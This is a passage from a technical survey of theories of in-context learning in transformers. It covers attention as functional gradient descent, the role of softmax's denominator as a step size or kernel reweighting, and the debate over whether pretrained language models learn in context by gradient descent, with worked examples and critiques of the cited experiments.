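A stationary point can be a minimum or a saddle point, and training moves away from saddle points. Training from a random starting point may not reach even a true minimum. The formal versions of both theorems are weaker still, showing only that weights of the predicted form can make the gradient arbitrarily small, not that any finite weights make it zero. The loss $e^{-t}$, for example, has a gradient that approaches zero as $t$ grows but never reaches it. For linear attention, the statement also holds trivially, because the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero and the network ignores its prompt.

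The proof goes further than the theorem by following an idealised training process that starts from weights of the predicted form. Averaging over rotations shows that the loss has no slope in directions that leave this form, so the weights keep it while the loss falls. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the gradient must eventually become arbitrarily small. If the starting weights already do better than predicting zero, the process therefore reaches nearly stationary weights that do better still. The argument does not cover random starting weights, which lack the predicted form, so Theorems 1 and 2 have no counterpart to Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's convergence proof for one linear layer.

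The theorems also don't determine the coefficient of $x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ in any layer. With the exponential kernel, this coefficient sets the width, so a different coefficient gives a different kernel.

To see where training leads, Cheng and colleagues trained three-layer transformers from random weights on prompts with 30 examples and five-coordinate inputs. They used the Adam optimiser with batches of 30,000 prompts, drew a new batch every ten steps, and averaged over three runs. They measured how far the product of key and query weights, after correcting for $\Sigma$, was from a multiple of the identity. This measure is 0 for an exact multiple and about 0.98 for a typical random $5\times5$ matrix.

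For most combinations of label distribution and attention type, the distance kept falling towards zero. In two combinations, a few of the matrices levelled off near 0.2, so about 4% of their squared norm lay outside the predicted form. Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether the optimiser had stalled or had found a different stationary point. The distance also levelled off in one combination when the layers could change the inputs as well. These results are better evidence about training than the theorems are, but they test only the form of the score matrix, not its scale.

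### Which attention suits which labels

Proposition 2 predicts that attention works best when its nonlinearity matches the kernel behind the labels. Cheng and colleagues tested this by generating labels from three Gaussian processes, with kernels $x\cdot x'$, $\max(0,x\cdot x')$ and $\exp(x\cdot x')$. They trained transformers with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention on data from each process. They varied the number of examples for three-layer networks, then varied the depth from one to eight layers with 6 and 14 examples.

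| Labels from | Setting | Most accurate attention |
|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel | Three layers | Linear, leaving softmax aside |
| ReLU function | 6 or 14 examples, varying depth | ReLU |
| Exponential kernel | Three layers, 6 or more examples | Softmax |
| Exponential kernel | 14 examples, six or more layers | Softmax and exponential nearly equal |
| Exponential kernel | 6 examples, five or more layers | Exponential |

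The matching rule holds among the linear, ReLU and exponential variants. ReLU attention had lower error than softmax on the ReLU labels but higher error on the exponential labels, so neither is better in general. Cheng and colleagues report the errors only as curves on a logarithmic scale, which makes the size of these differences hard to judge.

Proposition 2 does not cover the ReLU result, because $\max(0,x\cdot x')$ is not a reproducing kernel. On eight points spaced evenly around a circle, its matrix of values has an eigenvalue of −0.41, and a covariance matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced each negative eigenvalue with its absolute value before drawing the labels. This makes the covariance between two labels depend on all the inputs in the prompt, so no function of two inputs can reproduce it. That probably explains why, with 14 examples, ReLU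 attention's error stayed well above the Bayes-optimal error however many layers it had.

Softmax attention's lead on exponential labels at low depth is consistent with Proposition 2, whose guarantee holds only for unlimited depth. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps than functional gradient descent but uses the examples less efficiently. That would explain why softmax did well with few layers and fell behind with few examples. They did not test the conjecture separately.

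### When the kernel does not match

The optimality guarantee holds only if the attention kernel equals the kernel of the task. Nobody knows the right kernel for most real tasks, and a language model uses the same weights for many tasks. The architecture fixes the form of the attention kernel, and training the score matrix only stretches or rotates the kernel's inputs.

Softmax attention does not satisfy the condition even in principle. A reproducing kernel is symmetric, but softmax weights are not. In the three-point example, the query $(1,0)$ gives the context input $(0,1)$ a weight of 0.245, while the query $(0,1)$ gives $(1,0)$ a weight of 0.212. The weight between two points also changes when other examples join the prompt, so it isn't a function of two points at all. With the weights of Proposition 1, a softmax layer computes

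$$f_{\ell+1}(x)=f_\ell(x)+\frac{\eta}{\sum_j K(x_j,x)}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_\ell(x_i)\big)K(x_i,x),$$

where $K$ is the exponential kernel. The only departure from functional gradient descent is the denominator, which one can try to interpret as part of a step size that varies with the query.

The cost of a mismatch can be calculated exactly for a small prompt. Suppose the context inputs are those of the three-point example, the query is $(0,-1)$, and all the labels come from a Gaussian process with the exponential kernel. The expected squared errors are then:

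| Predictor | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Kernel $\exp(x\cdot x')$, unlimited layers (Bayes-optimal) | 2.03 |
| Softmax attention, one layer | 2.34 |
| Softmax attention, unlimited layers | 2.38 |
| Kernel $\exp(5\,x\cdot x')$, unlimited layers | 2.69 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.72 |
| Kernel $x\cdot x'$, unlimited layers | 6.17 |

The exponential kernel with scores five times too large is barely better than ignoring the prompt, because its influence fades before it reaches the query. The linear kernel is much worse because it forces the values at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ to be opposites, whereas this process makes them positively correlated. A trained linear network would avoid such a large error by taking smaller steps. Softmax attention loses some accuracy and gains nothing here from extra depth. This case has only one query and three examples, but it agrees with the experiments,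 in which exponential attention overtook softmax with few examples and many layers.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that even when the nonlinearity does not match the task, layers that also transform the inputs may still recover the Bayes-optimal prediction, although they do not prove it. Several heads with different kernels let one architecture match more tasks, and earlier layers can learn features for which a simple kernel is enough. Badiei Khuzani, Honnaiah and colleagues (2026) instead learned the kernel from labelled data for text classification in *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers*. On movie-review sentiment, this raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.1% with one type of feature and lowered it from 80.5% to 79.0% with another.

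### From functions to operators

In some applications, the inputs and labels are themselves functions. For example, a physicist might want to use the current temperature across a plate to predict the temperature across it an hour later. The unknown is an operator, a map from functions to functions, and each context example is a pair of an initial state $g_i$ and a later state $v_i$. Continuum transformers handle such data by replacing the weight matrices with linear operators. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (Mishra, Patel and Tewari, 2025) extends the results of Cheng and colleagues to this setting.

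The main change is to the kernel. A residual is now a function, so multiplying it by a number is too restrictive, and $\kappa(g,g')$ is instead a linear operator that acts on it. The step for the estimated operator $O$ has the same form as before:

$$O_{\ell+1}\,g=O_\ell\,g+\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\kappa(g_i,g)\,\big(v_i-O_\ell\,g_i\big).$$

In the experiments, $\kappa$ is the product of an ordinary kernel, which measures how similar the two input functions are, and an integral, which smooths the residual across space. Mishra and colleagues proved that one layer can perform this step, and that with matching Gaussian labels the prediction approaches the Bayes-optimal one as depth grows. Their proof repeats the misprint, evaluating the current estimate at the query instead of at the context input.

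The experiments used four kernels, with the weights fixed at the theoretical values and 50 random operators for each kernel. In every case, the attention whose kernel matched the data had the lowest error once the network was deep enough. Here too, the errors appear only as curves. The match was looser than the theorem requires, because each operator was a random weighted sum of kernel functions, which makes the covariance of the labels a sum of products of kernel values rather than the kernel itself. The advantage of matching therefore seems to hold under small deviations from the theorem's assumption.

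The theorem of Mishra and colleagues, like the earlier ones, shows only that the gradient of the loss can become arbitrarily small, although they describe the gradient-descent weights as minimisers. They trained networks with 250 layers and compared the query and key operators of ten randomly chosen layers in each of five runs. The operators became nearly proportional to one another, including for the three kernels that violate the theorem's assumptions. This agrees with the theorem's prediction that they are all multiples of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. However, $\Sigma$ is not known explicitly in these experiments, so Mishra and colleagues could not check whether the operators had converged to multiples of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ in particular.

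All the operators in these tests were synthetic. For a real physical equation, the distribution of operators follows from the distribution of its parameters and rarely has an explicit formula. Mishra and colleagues leave the choice of a matching kernel for such equations to future work.

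## Softmax attention as a gradient step whose size depends on the query

Functional gradient descent explains the numerator of softmax attention, $\sum_i y_iK(x_i,x)$ with the exponential kernel $K$, but the gradient doesn't explain the division by $\sum_j K(x_j,x)$. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Sara Dragutinović, Andrew Saxe and Aaditya Singh propose that the denominator is part of the step size.

### The denominator as a step size

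Their model sorts inputs into $C$ classes, with one function per class. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Each label $y_i$ is a list of $C$ numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Every class starts with probability $1/C$, so one functional gradient step from zero gives

$$f(x)=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(y_i-\frac1C\mathbf 1\Big)K(x_i,x),$$

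where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. The $1/C$ term lowers the values of all classes at $x$ by the same amount. The softmax that turns these values into class probabilities ignores a shift that all classes share, so the term drops out and the values that matter are $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_iK(x_i,x)$.

Now let $K$ be a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ and give every input length one, as in the Nadaraya–Watson identity. Softmax attention with scores $x_i\cdot x/\sigma^2$, and a value matrix that multiplies the labels by a constant $c$, outputs $c\sum_i y_iK(x_i,x)/\sum_j K(x_j,x)$. This equals the gradient step if

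$$\eta(x)=\frac{c}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n K(x_j,x)} .$$

The step size is thus a constant divided by the average kernel value between the query and the context inputs, so it is larger when fewer context inputs lie near the query. On the three-point example with $c=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the step size is 2.00 at the query $(1,0)$, 1.73 at $(0,1)$, and 3.44 at $(0,-1)$, which is far from all three context inputs.

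### Classes on a sphere

To test whether training produces this solution, Dragutinović and colleagues built a classification task on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. For each prompt, they drew $C=5$ random class vectors, hidden from the model, and assigned every point on the sphere to the class with the closest vector. The prompt contained $n=100$ labelled points, 20 from each class, so the model could not use label frequency to predict the query's class. They chose the query by picking a class at random and then a random point in its region.

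They trained linear and softmax versions of a single attention head, with no other layers, for $d=2$, 3, 5 and 10. They fitted the constants of the predicted algorithm by grid search over 10,000 prompts. They then compared the algorithm with the trained head on each of 512 prompts, using the loss, the probability of the correct class and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. During training, they also tracked how far apart the algorithm's and the head's predictions were, and whether both responded in the same way to small changes in the query.

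The linear head matched one ordinary gradient step in every dimension tested. The softmax head closely matched a gradient step whose size depends on the query for $d=3$ and $d=5$. For $d=2$, its attention was so concentrated that how its output responds to changes in the query could not be computed reliably, so only the other measures were compared.

The trained weights also give the constants, which for $d=3$ were $c=7.15$ and a kernel width of 0.30. With this width, an example 60 degrees from the query gets 0.4% of the weight of one at the query. Each class's final value is $c$ times its share of the attention, so this model cannot give a class more than 99.7% probability. Lowering $c$ to 5 and widening the kernel by about a tenth made the algorithm's predictions visibly different from the model's, so the close match depended on the specific values of the constants.

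The match was looser for $d=10$, where $c$ was still growing after six million training steps. A grid search found that the best value of $c$ was about 8,000. Such a large $c$ makes sense only if the classes' shares of attention differ by around a thousandth, since otherwise every prediction would be close to certain. The attention weights must then be almost equal, so the layer behaves much like linear attention.

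### What the width and the varying step each contribute

Unlike a linear layer, softmax attention here has a learnable kernel width and a varying step size. Dragutinović and colleagues separated these two differences by comparing four models at $d=2$ over a range of prompt lengths.

| Model | Kernel width | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | Fixed |
| Softmax attention with $\sigma=1$ | Fixed in advance | Varies with the query |
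| One Gaussian kernel step | Best value from grid search | Fixed |
| Full softmax attention | Learned | Varies with the query |

The Gaussian kernel step with a fixed size was about as accurate as full softmax attention but had a higher loss. With $\sigma=1$, softmax attention gained little from its varying step size. The paper concludes that softmax attention benefits from both the Gaussian kernel and the varying step size.

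The accuracy result follows partly from the algebra, because at any given query the step size multiplies the values of all classes by the same positive number and so cannot change which class has the highest value. Two models with the same kernel width therefore have exactly the same accuracy, whatever their step sizes. The model with $\sigma=1$ was also a weak test of the varying step, because on the unit circle its largest weight is at most 7.4 times its smallest. In the power series of the exponential, the constant term adds equally to every class, because the classes are balanced, and the next term is linear attention. This model therefore ranks the classes much as a linear layer does.

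The step size does affect confidence. Suppose one query has ten context examples right beside it, six from class A and four from class B, and another query has only two, both from A. All other examples are too far away to count. A kernel step with $\eta/n=1$ gives A a lead of 2 at both queries, and so a probability of 88%. Softmax attention uses each class's share of the nearby examples instead of its count. With $c=4$, it gives A 69% at the first query and 98% at the second, which better reflects the evidence.

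To test this in two dimensions, Dragutinović and colleagues selected 3,996 prompts with unevenly spread inputs and placed the query in either the most crowded or the emptiest part of the circle. The best fixed step size differed between the two places, so no single value was best in both. The step size that varied with the query came close to the best value in each.

But the design of the task helps here. Every class has 20 examples however small its region is, so the crowded parts of the circle are where several small regions meet and the label is harder to predict. Empty parts tend to lie inside one large region. In many other problems, a model should be less confident about a query far from all the examples. A Gaussian kernel step does become less confident there because its kernel values approach zero, but softmax attention weights still sum to one across the examples.

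### Attending to the most distant examples

Some of the trained softmax heads attended to the examples furthest from the query and subtracted their labels ("elimination"), rather than copying labels from nearby examples ("selection"). Dragutinović and colleagues trained models from 20 random starts per setting and found that selection was more common, but elimination appeared more often when there were few classes. They left the explanation for future work.

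With two classes, each class occupies exactly half of the sphere, so the point opposite the query always belongs to the other class. Flipping every context input to the opposite side and swapping the two labels produces an equally likely prompt and turns elimination into selection. The two solutions therefore have exactly the same expected loss, and which one the model learns depends only on the random start. With five classes, learning which class lies opposite the query rules out only one answer and leaves four, so selection is better.

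The gradient-descent account also doesn't cover elimination. Its weights are proportional to $\exp(-x_i\cdot x/\sigma^2)$, which is not a reproducing kernel because the matrix of its values on two opposite points has a negative eigenvalue. Softmax attention can therefore learn a good classifier that isn't a functional gradient step with the kernel it computes.

### Is a varying step still gradient descent?

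If the step size can be any function of the query, calling a prediction a gradient step means little. For a single numerical label, one step from zero predicts $\eta(x)\,g(x)$, with $g(x)=\sum_i y_iK(x_i,x)$. Any prediction $p(x)$ can be written this way by setting $\eta(x)=p(x)/g(x)$ wherever $g(x)$ isn't zero. The claim about softmax attention is more specific because softmax's step size is always positive, follows one formula and doesn't depend on the labels. Even so, one step from zero doesn't compare a prediction with a label, which is what gradient descent is supposed to do.

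A better test is to repeat the step. Go back to regression and let each layer subtract its update from the label slots, as in the construction of Cheng and colleagues. Let $\mathbf K$ be the matrix of kernel values among the context inputs and $\mathbf D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. If $\mathbf r$ is the vector of residuals at the context points, a softmax layer with value weight $\eta$ changes it to

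$$\mathbf r\ \leftarrow\ (I-\eta\,\mathbf D^{-1}\mathbf K)\,\mathbf r .$$

Each layer smooths the residuals with attention weights and subtracts the result. Whether this shrinks them depends on the eigenvalues of $\mathbf D^{-1}\mathbf K$, which is not symmetric and could in principle have complex ones. However,

$$\mathbf D^{1/2}\big(\mathbf D^{-1}\mathbf K\big)\mathbf D^{-1/2}=\mathbf D^{-1/2}\,\mathbf K\,\mathbf D^{-1/2},$$

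and multiplying a matrix by $\mathbf D^{1/2}$ on one side and its inverse on the other leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The matrix on the right is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so the eigenvalues are real and at least 0. They are also at most 1, because the rows of $\mathbf D^{-1}\mathbf K$ contain nonnegative numbers that add up to one, and averaging can never produce a value larger than the largest input.

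With $\eta=1$, each component of the residuals therefore shrinks by a factor between 0 and 1 at every layer, and if $\mathbf K$ is invertible they all go to zero. At the context points, this is preconditioned gradient descent on the weighted error

$$L_D(f)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n D(x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,\qquad D(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n K(x_j,x).$$

The gradient with respect to the fitted values is $-\mathbf D\mathbf r$, and multiplying it by the positive semidefinite matrix $\mathbf D^{-1}\mathbf K\mathbf D^{-1}$ gives the softmax update. The loss needs the weights because the update can increase the unweighted sum of squared errors. For example, with context inputs 2 and 2.2 on a line and the exponential kernel, the update changes residuals of 1 and −0.81 to 1.08 and −0.71.

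The same idea works away from the context points. For a given set of context inputs, $K(x,x')/\big(D(x)D(x')\big)$ is again a reproducing kernel, since dividing by a function of each input only rescales the features. A functional gradient step on $L_D$ with this kernel and a fixed step size $\eta$ adds

$$\eta\sum_{i=1}^n D(x_i)\,r_i\,\frac{K(x_i,x)}{D(x_i)\,D(x)}=\frac{\eta}{D(x)}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,K(x_i,x),$$

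where $r_i$ is the residual at $x_i$. This is exactly the softmax layer. So a stack of such layers does perform functional gradient descent, and the step size doesn't have to vary. What varies is the kernel and the weighting of the errors, which depend on where the inputs in the prompt happen to lie. A description with one fixed kernel for all prompts is not available.

The denominator also removes the fixed step's tendency to diverge on longer prompts. Duplicating the context doubles both $\mathbf K$ and $\mathbf D$, so the nonzero eigenvalues of $\mathbf D^{-1}\mathbf K$ don't change, and any $\eta$ below 2 avoids divergence at every prompt length.

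### Repeated smoothing and boosting

The table tracks the three-point example with the exponential kernel and $\eta=1$. The true values are 1 at $(1,0)$ and 0 at $(0,-1)$. The third column gives the variance of the prediction at $(1,0)$ as a multiple of the label noise variance.

| Layers | Prediction at $(1,0)$ | Sum of squared weights at $(1,0)$ | Prediction at $(0,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.511 | 0.845 |
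| 2 | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.891 | 0.835 | 1.080 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1.258 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1.270 |

At the query $(1,0)$, which is also a context input, the prediction approaches the correct label. At $(0,-1)$ it moves further from the correct label and ends above every label in the prompt. The weights still add up to one, but with many layers the example at $(0,1)$ gets a weight of −0.27 for this second query, so the prediction is no longer an ordinary average.

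The statistician John Tukey described the two-round version of this procedure in 1977 as "twicing", which smooths the data, smooths the residuals and adds the two results. Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu studied many rounds in 2003 as a form of boosting, which builds a strong predictor by repeatedly fitting a weak one to the residuals. They showed that, for symmetric smoothers with suitable eigenvalues, each round reduces the bias by at least a constant factor, while the variance rises by smaller and smaller amounts. The matrix $\mathbf D^{-1}\mathbf K$ isn't symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix.

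The gain from a second round is largest for smooth functions. Suppose the context inputs are dense and evenly spaced on a line, and the target is a wave. If the bandwidth is the wavelength divided by $4\pi$, Gaussian smoothing reduces the wave's height by 11.8%. A second round recovers most of the loss and leaves an error of 1.4%. It also helps at the edge of the data. In the earlier example with inputs and labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, a second round raises the prediction at the query 3 from 2.48 to 2.80.

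A narrower window can have the same effect, however. In the three-point example, one softmax layer with its scores multiplied by 1.59 also predicts 0.836 at $(1,0)$, and its sum of squared weights is 0.673 instead of 0.712. People usually choose the number of boosting rounds for each dataset, stopping before the method fits the noise. A transformer has the same number of layers for every prompt, so it would have to learn a compromise across prompts.

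Repeating the step also requires a reproducing kernel, whereas a single average requires only nonnegative weights. Without a reproducing kernel, $\mathbf D^{-1}\mathbf K$ can have a negative eigenvalue, which makes part of the residual grow. With the box function on the points 0, 1 and 2, for example, it has an eigenvalue of $-\tfrac16$, so one component of the residual grows by a sixth in every round. Softmax layers avoid this because the exponential is a reproducing kernel.

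### Any softmax layer as one step

The constructions so far assume particular weight matrices and tokens that combine an input with its label. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, dropped both assumptions. For any softmax layer, they define a second model, the "dual model" $f(z)=W\phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is the feature map of the exponential kernel. Each token supplies a training pair, with its key vector $k_i$ as the input and its value vector $v_i$ as the target. They prove that the layer's output equals the dual model's prediction at the query vector $q$ after one gradient step on

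$$\mathcal L(W)=-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\cdot W\phi(k_i).$$

When a query attends only to the context, one gradient step of size $\eta$ from $W=0$ gives $W=\frac1D\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$. Applying this $W$ to $\phi(q)$ gives $\frac1D\sum_i v_i\exp(k_i\cdot q)$, which is softmax attention.

Ren and Liu call $D$ a constant in their theorem, but it is the softmax denominator, $\sum_j\exp(k_j\cdot q)$, which changes with the query. The varying step size therefore appears in the dual model's loss, and the training objective depends on the test input. Ren and Liu also derive a bound on how well the dual model generalises from a limited number of tokens, but they drop $D$ to do so. The bound therefore does not cover the normalization that distinguishes softmax attention from an unnormalized kernel.

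Gradient descent on this loss is also learning only in a weak sense, because the loss is linear in $W$ and has no minimum. Its gradient does not depend on what the model currently predicts, so a second step would add the same update again. Least squares has the same gradient at $W=0$ up to a constant factor, so we cannot tell from a single step which of the two losses a layer is using.

Ren and Liu checked the equivalence on a layer trained for linear regression with 11-dimensional inputs, approximating the exponential kernel with 1,200 random features. After one pass through the 15 context tokens, the dual model's prediction matched the layer's output. This match follows from the algebra for any weights, so it does not show which weights training tends to produce.

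Their attempts to improve attention are a harder test of the idea. Because the loss allows $W$ to grow without limit, they added a penalty on its size, which corresponds to a small change in the attention layer. The penalty made the trained layer worse, and reversing its sign made training faster. Passing the keys through a small neural network helped, a change they made by analogy with data augmentation. The dual model can suggest changes to attention, but it did not reliably predict which would work.

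### Several steps with categories as labels

A second gradient step in classification needs more than subtraction, because the class probabilities have to be worked out afresh. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, found a way to compute them with attention. They give each class $c$ a learned vector $w_c$ and let the unknown function $f$ have vectors as values. The probability of class $c$ at $x$ is proportional to $\exp(w_c\cdot f(x))$, and one functional gradient step on the cross-entropy loss is

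$$f(x)\ \leftarrow\ f(x)+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(w_{y_i}-\bar w(x_i)\big)\,K(x_i,x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $w_{y_i}$ is the vector of the correct class and $\bar w(x_i)$ is the average class vector under the current probabilities.

This average is exactly a softmax attention output. If the query vector is $f(x_i)$, and the keys and values are both the class vectors, attention computes

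$$\bar w(x_i)=\frac{\sum_c \exp(w_c\cdot f(x_i))\,w_c}{\sum_c\exp(w_c\cdot f(x_i))}.$$

Each gradient step therefore takes two attention layers. In the first, one head updates $f$, while another erases the old $\bar w$ by making each token attend only to itself. The second layer attends to the class vectors and writes the new $\bar w$. The denominator in this second layer makes the class probabilities add up to one rather than setting a step size, and the gradient step would be wrong without it.

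Wang and colleagues state that these weights are a stationary point of the training loss, assuming that the first layer compares only inputs, the distribution of inputs is unchanged by rotation, and the second layer computes $\bar w$ exactly. They infer that a trained model will perform gradient descent, but a stationary point alone does not imply this. Their experiments give the inference some support. On synthetic data with 25 classes and ten examples per prompt, ordinary trained attention matched a version restricted to gradient descent once it had enough training prompts. With two steps, it needed more than 25,000 prompts, while the restricted version needed fewer than 5,000. In a smaller problem with softmax attention, the learned matrices showed that the scores did not depend on the labels and were nearly a multiple of the plain inner product.

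A test on real images used 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for training and the other 100 for testing. Each prompt contained ten labelled images from each of five classes, plus a query image from one of them. The inputs were 512 features from VGG, an older image-recognition network. The baseline was a linear classifier trained from scratch on each test prompt for 500 epochs. With one gradient step, the restricted model was slightly less accurate than this classifier, but with two or three steps it matched the classifier almost exactly with no retraining.

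This shows that the algorithm works on real features, but not that an ordinary transformer would learn it, because the experiment imposed the gradient-descent form. The attention layers were not trained on the test classes, but the VGG networks that produced the features may have been, since the standard versions were trained on all 1,000 classes. The comparison was with a linear classifier, so it provides little evidence about the value of a nonlinear kernel.

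Wang and colleagues also trained one-layer models to continue children's stories. Their gradient-descent model compared only the positions of words. In GPT-4o's ratings of 200 story endings, it scored somewhat below a one-layer transformer, and adding a feed-forward layer closed nearly all of the gap. The gradient-descent model had about 8,000 attention parameters, compared with the transformer's 6 million. But both models scored poorly compared with the true endings, and because the gradient-descent model attends by position alone, it doesn't compare a query with similar examples.

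### The dispute over pretrained language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues argued in 2023 that large language models learn in context by a hidden form of fine-tuning, with attention acting as a gradient step, even though the models are trained on text rather than on prompts full of regression problems. The derivation they rely on, laid out in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (2024), starts by replacing softmax attention with linear attention, so it leaves out both the exponential and the denominator.

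Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the literature had confused two claims. The first is that some set of transformer weights can perform gradient descent on a given task, and the second is that the weights of language models trained on ordinary text do so. Constructions such as that of von Oswald and colleagues prove the first claim, but training on regression prompts does not establish the second.

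Some of their arguments are about the weights. In a construction the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This is weak evidence, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the token vectors, and changing the weight matrices to match, turns a sparse construction into a dense one with the same predictions. They also point out that the construction contains the factor $\eta/n$, and that fixed weights cannot adjust to the number of examples in a prompt. This is a problem for linear attention, but softmax attention solves it because its denominator grows with the number of examples.

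Their argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but a language model's output depends on their order in the prompt. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more across these orders than they did after fine-tuning with methods that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but also with kernel smoothing and every other method that ignores order, so it does not favour any of them over gradient descent. Part of the effect arises because each token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. Ren and Liu cite work showing that linear attention with this restriction resembles online gradient descent, which updates after each example and so depends on order.

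Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four text-classification datasets. They either gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples, updating all of the weights or only one layer's value matrix. They measured accuracy and how far the ten most probable next words agreed between the two methods. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and its word probabilities differed clearly from those after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reached 36% to 49% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%.

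These results are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning imitates ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against the theory that each attention layer takes one gradient step. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 200 epochs on a handful of examples, long enough to overfit. Their overlap measure is also very strict. Most pairs of fine-tuned models that differed only in learning rate and training time had little overlap too, so low overlap does not show that a model isn't using gradient descent. Fine-tuning a value matrix also does not test functional gradient descent, which keeps its current estimate in the token vectors rather than in a weight matrix. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible hidden models and that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis.

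Ren and Liu reply that their gradient step takes place in the dual model, not in the language model's own weights, so a difference between prompting and fine-tuning does not contradict their account. This is correct, but their equivalence holds for every softmax layer, including one with random weights, so no behaviour of a language model can be evidence for or against it.

According to Ren and Liu, Deutch and colleagues found in 2024 that the measures Dai, Sun and colleagues used as evidence had shortcomings, and proposed a variant of gradient descent that respects the order of the layers and imitates in-context learning better. Researchers also disagree about which algorithm transformers use, even on linear regression. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports an argument that they use higher-order optimisation, which accounts for the curvature of the error and converges in far fewer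 steps than gradient descent.

A model that has learned the gradient step may later lose it. Dragutinović and colleagues added a feed-forward layer to their softmax head and drew the classes from 16 fixed sets of class vectors, few enough to memorise. Accuracy on new sets rose, then fell as training continued. When accuracy peaked, the attention weights resembled those of the kernel gradient step, but by the end of training they no longer did. In-context learning was more persistent with 512 or more sets. Language models train on both patterns that recur often enough to memorise and tasks that appear only once, so whether they learn in context by gradient descent may depend on the task and the stage of training.

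## Finding the one relevant token among many

Smoothing works when tokens near the query have similar labels, but not when the answer depends on a single token, as when a question asks for a phone number that appears once in a long document. Suppose that each of $n$ tokens holds an independent value with mean zero and variance one, and the correct answer is the value at position $r$. If a layer gives the tokens weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$, its expected squared error is

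$$(1-a_r)^2+\sum_{i\neq r}a_i^2 .$$

Any weight on a token other than the relevant one adds error. Equal weights of $1/n$ on all $n$ tokens give an error of $1-1/n$, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

### A regression task with one relevant token

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, studied a version of this problem called single-location regression. Each sequence has $n$ tokens with $d$ coordinates. Two hidden directions, $k^*$ and $v^*$, are the same for all sequences. The first helps to identify the relevant token, and the second determines the label:

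$$y=\frac{x_r\cdot v^*}{\sqrt d}.$$

The position $r$ changes from one sequence to the next. The projection of token $i$ onto $k^*$ is $s_i^*=x_i\cdot k^*/\sqrt d$. The task has two variants, and in both, the signal strength $\nu$ determines how much information the projections carry about $r$.

- **Shifted token.** The tokens are standard Gaussian, except that the relevant one has moved along $k^*$, so its projection has mean $\sqrt\nu$ instead of 0.
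- **Largest projection.** All the tokens are standard Gaussian, and token $i$ is the relevant one with probability proportional to $\exp(\nu s_i^*)$. As $\nu$ goes to infinity, the relevant token is always the one with the largest projection.

At $\nu=0$ the tokens contain no clue to the position. The length $n$ can also vary between sequences.

The attention layer learns two vectors, $k$ and $v$. Token $i$ has the score $s_i=x_i\cdot k/\sqrt d$ and the value $z_i=x_i\cdot v/\sqrt d$, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of the values. It needs no separate query because the same feature marks the relevant token in every sequence. This makes the task simpler than in-context regression, where each prompt has its own rule. Here $k$ and $v$ can store the rule, and the layer only has to infer the relevant token's position from the prompt.

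### Why softmax reaches the lowest possible error

The Bayes-optimal predictor is given $k^*$ and $v^*$ but not $r$. Under squared error, its best prediction is the average of the possible answers, each weighted by the posterior probability that its position is the relevant one. An attention layer with these probabilities as its weights computes this average.

In the shifted-token variant, a projection $s$ is $\exp(\sqrt\nu\,s-\nu/2)$ times as likely if the token is relevant as if it isn't, since this is the ratio of two Gaussian densities with the same variance. All positions are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

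$$P(r=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\sqrt\nu\,s_i^*)}{\sum_j\exp(\sqrt\nu\,s_j^*)} .$$

This posterior is a softmax: the exponential comes from the Gaussian densities and the denominator from Bayes' rule. A softmax layer with $k=\sqrt\nu\,k^*$ and $v=v^*$ therefore makes the Bayes-optimal prediction, and its error is the average probability that the posterior gives to the wrong positions. In the largest-projection variant, the posterior is also a softmax, with $\nu$ in place of $\sqrt\nu$.

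Proposition 4.2 in the paper covers both cases. It assumes that the ratio of the likelihoods of any two positions $i$ and $j$ is $\exp\big(c\,(s_i^*-s_j^*)\big)$, where $c\ge 0$ is the same for all sequences and lengths. Under this assumption, the best softmax layer attains the Bayes risk, the lowest possible expected error.

### What linear attention loses

Duranthon and colleagues define linear attention here as the sum of the values weighted by $1+s_i$, the first two terms of the exponential's power series. They include the 1 to help training. Without it, $k$ and $v$ would have interchangeable roles, and the gradient at a random starting point would not move them toward the hidden directions.

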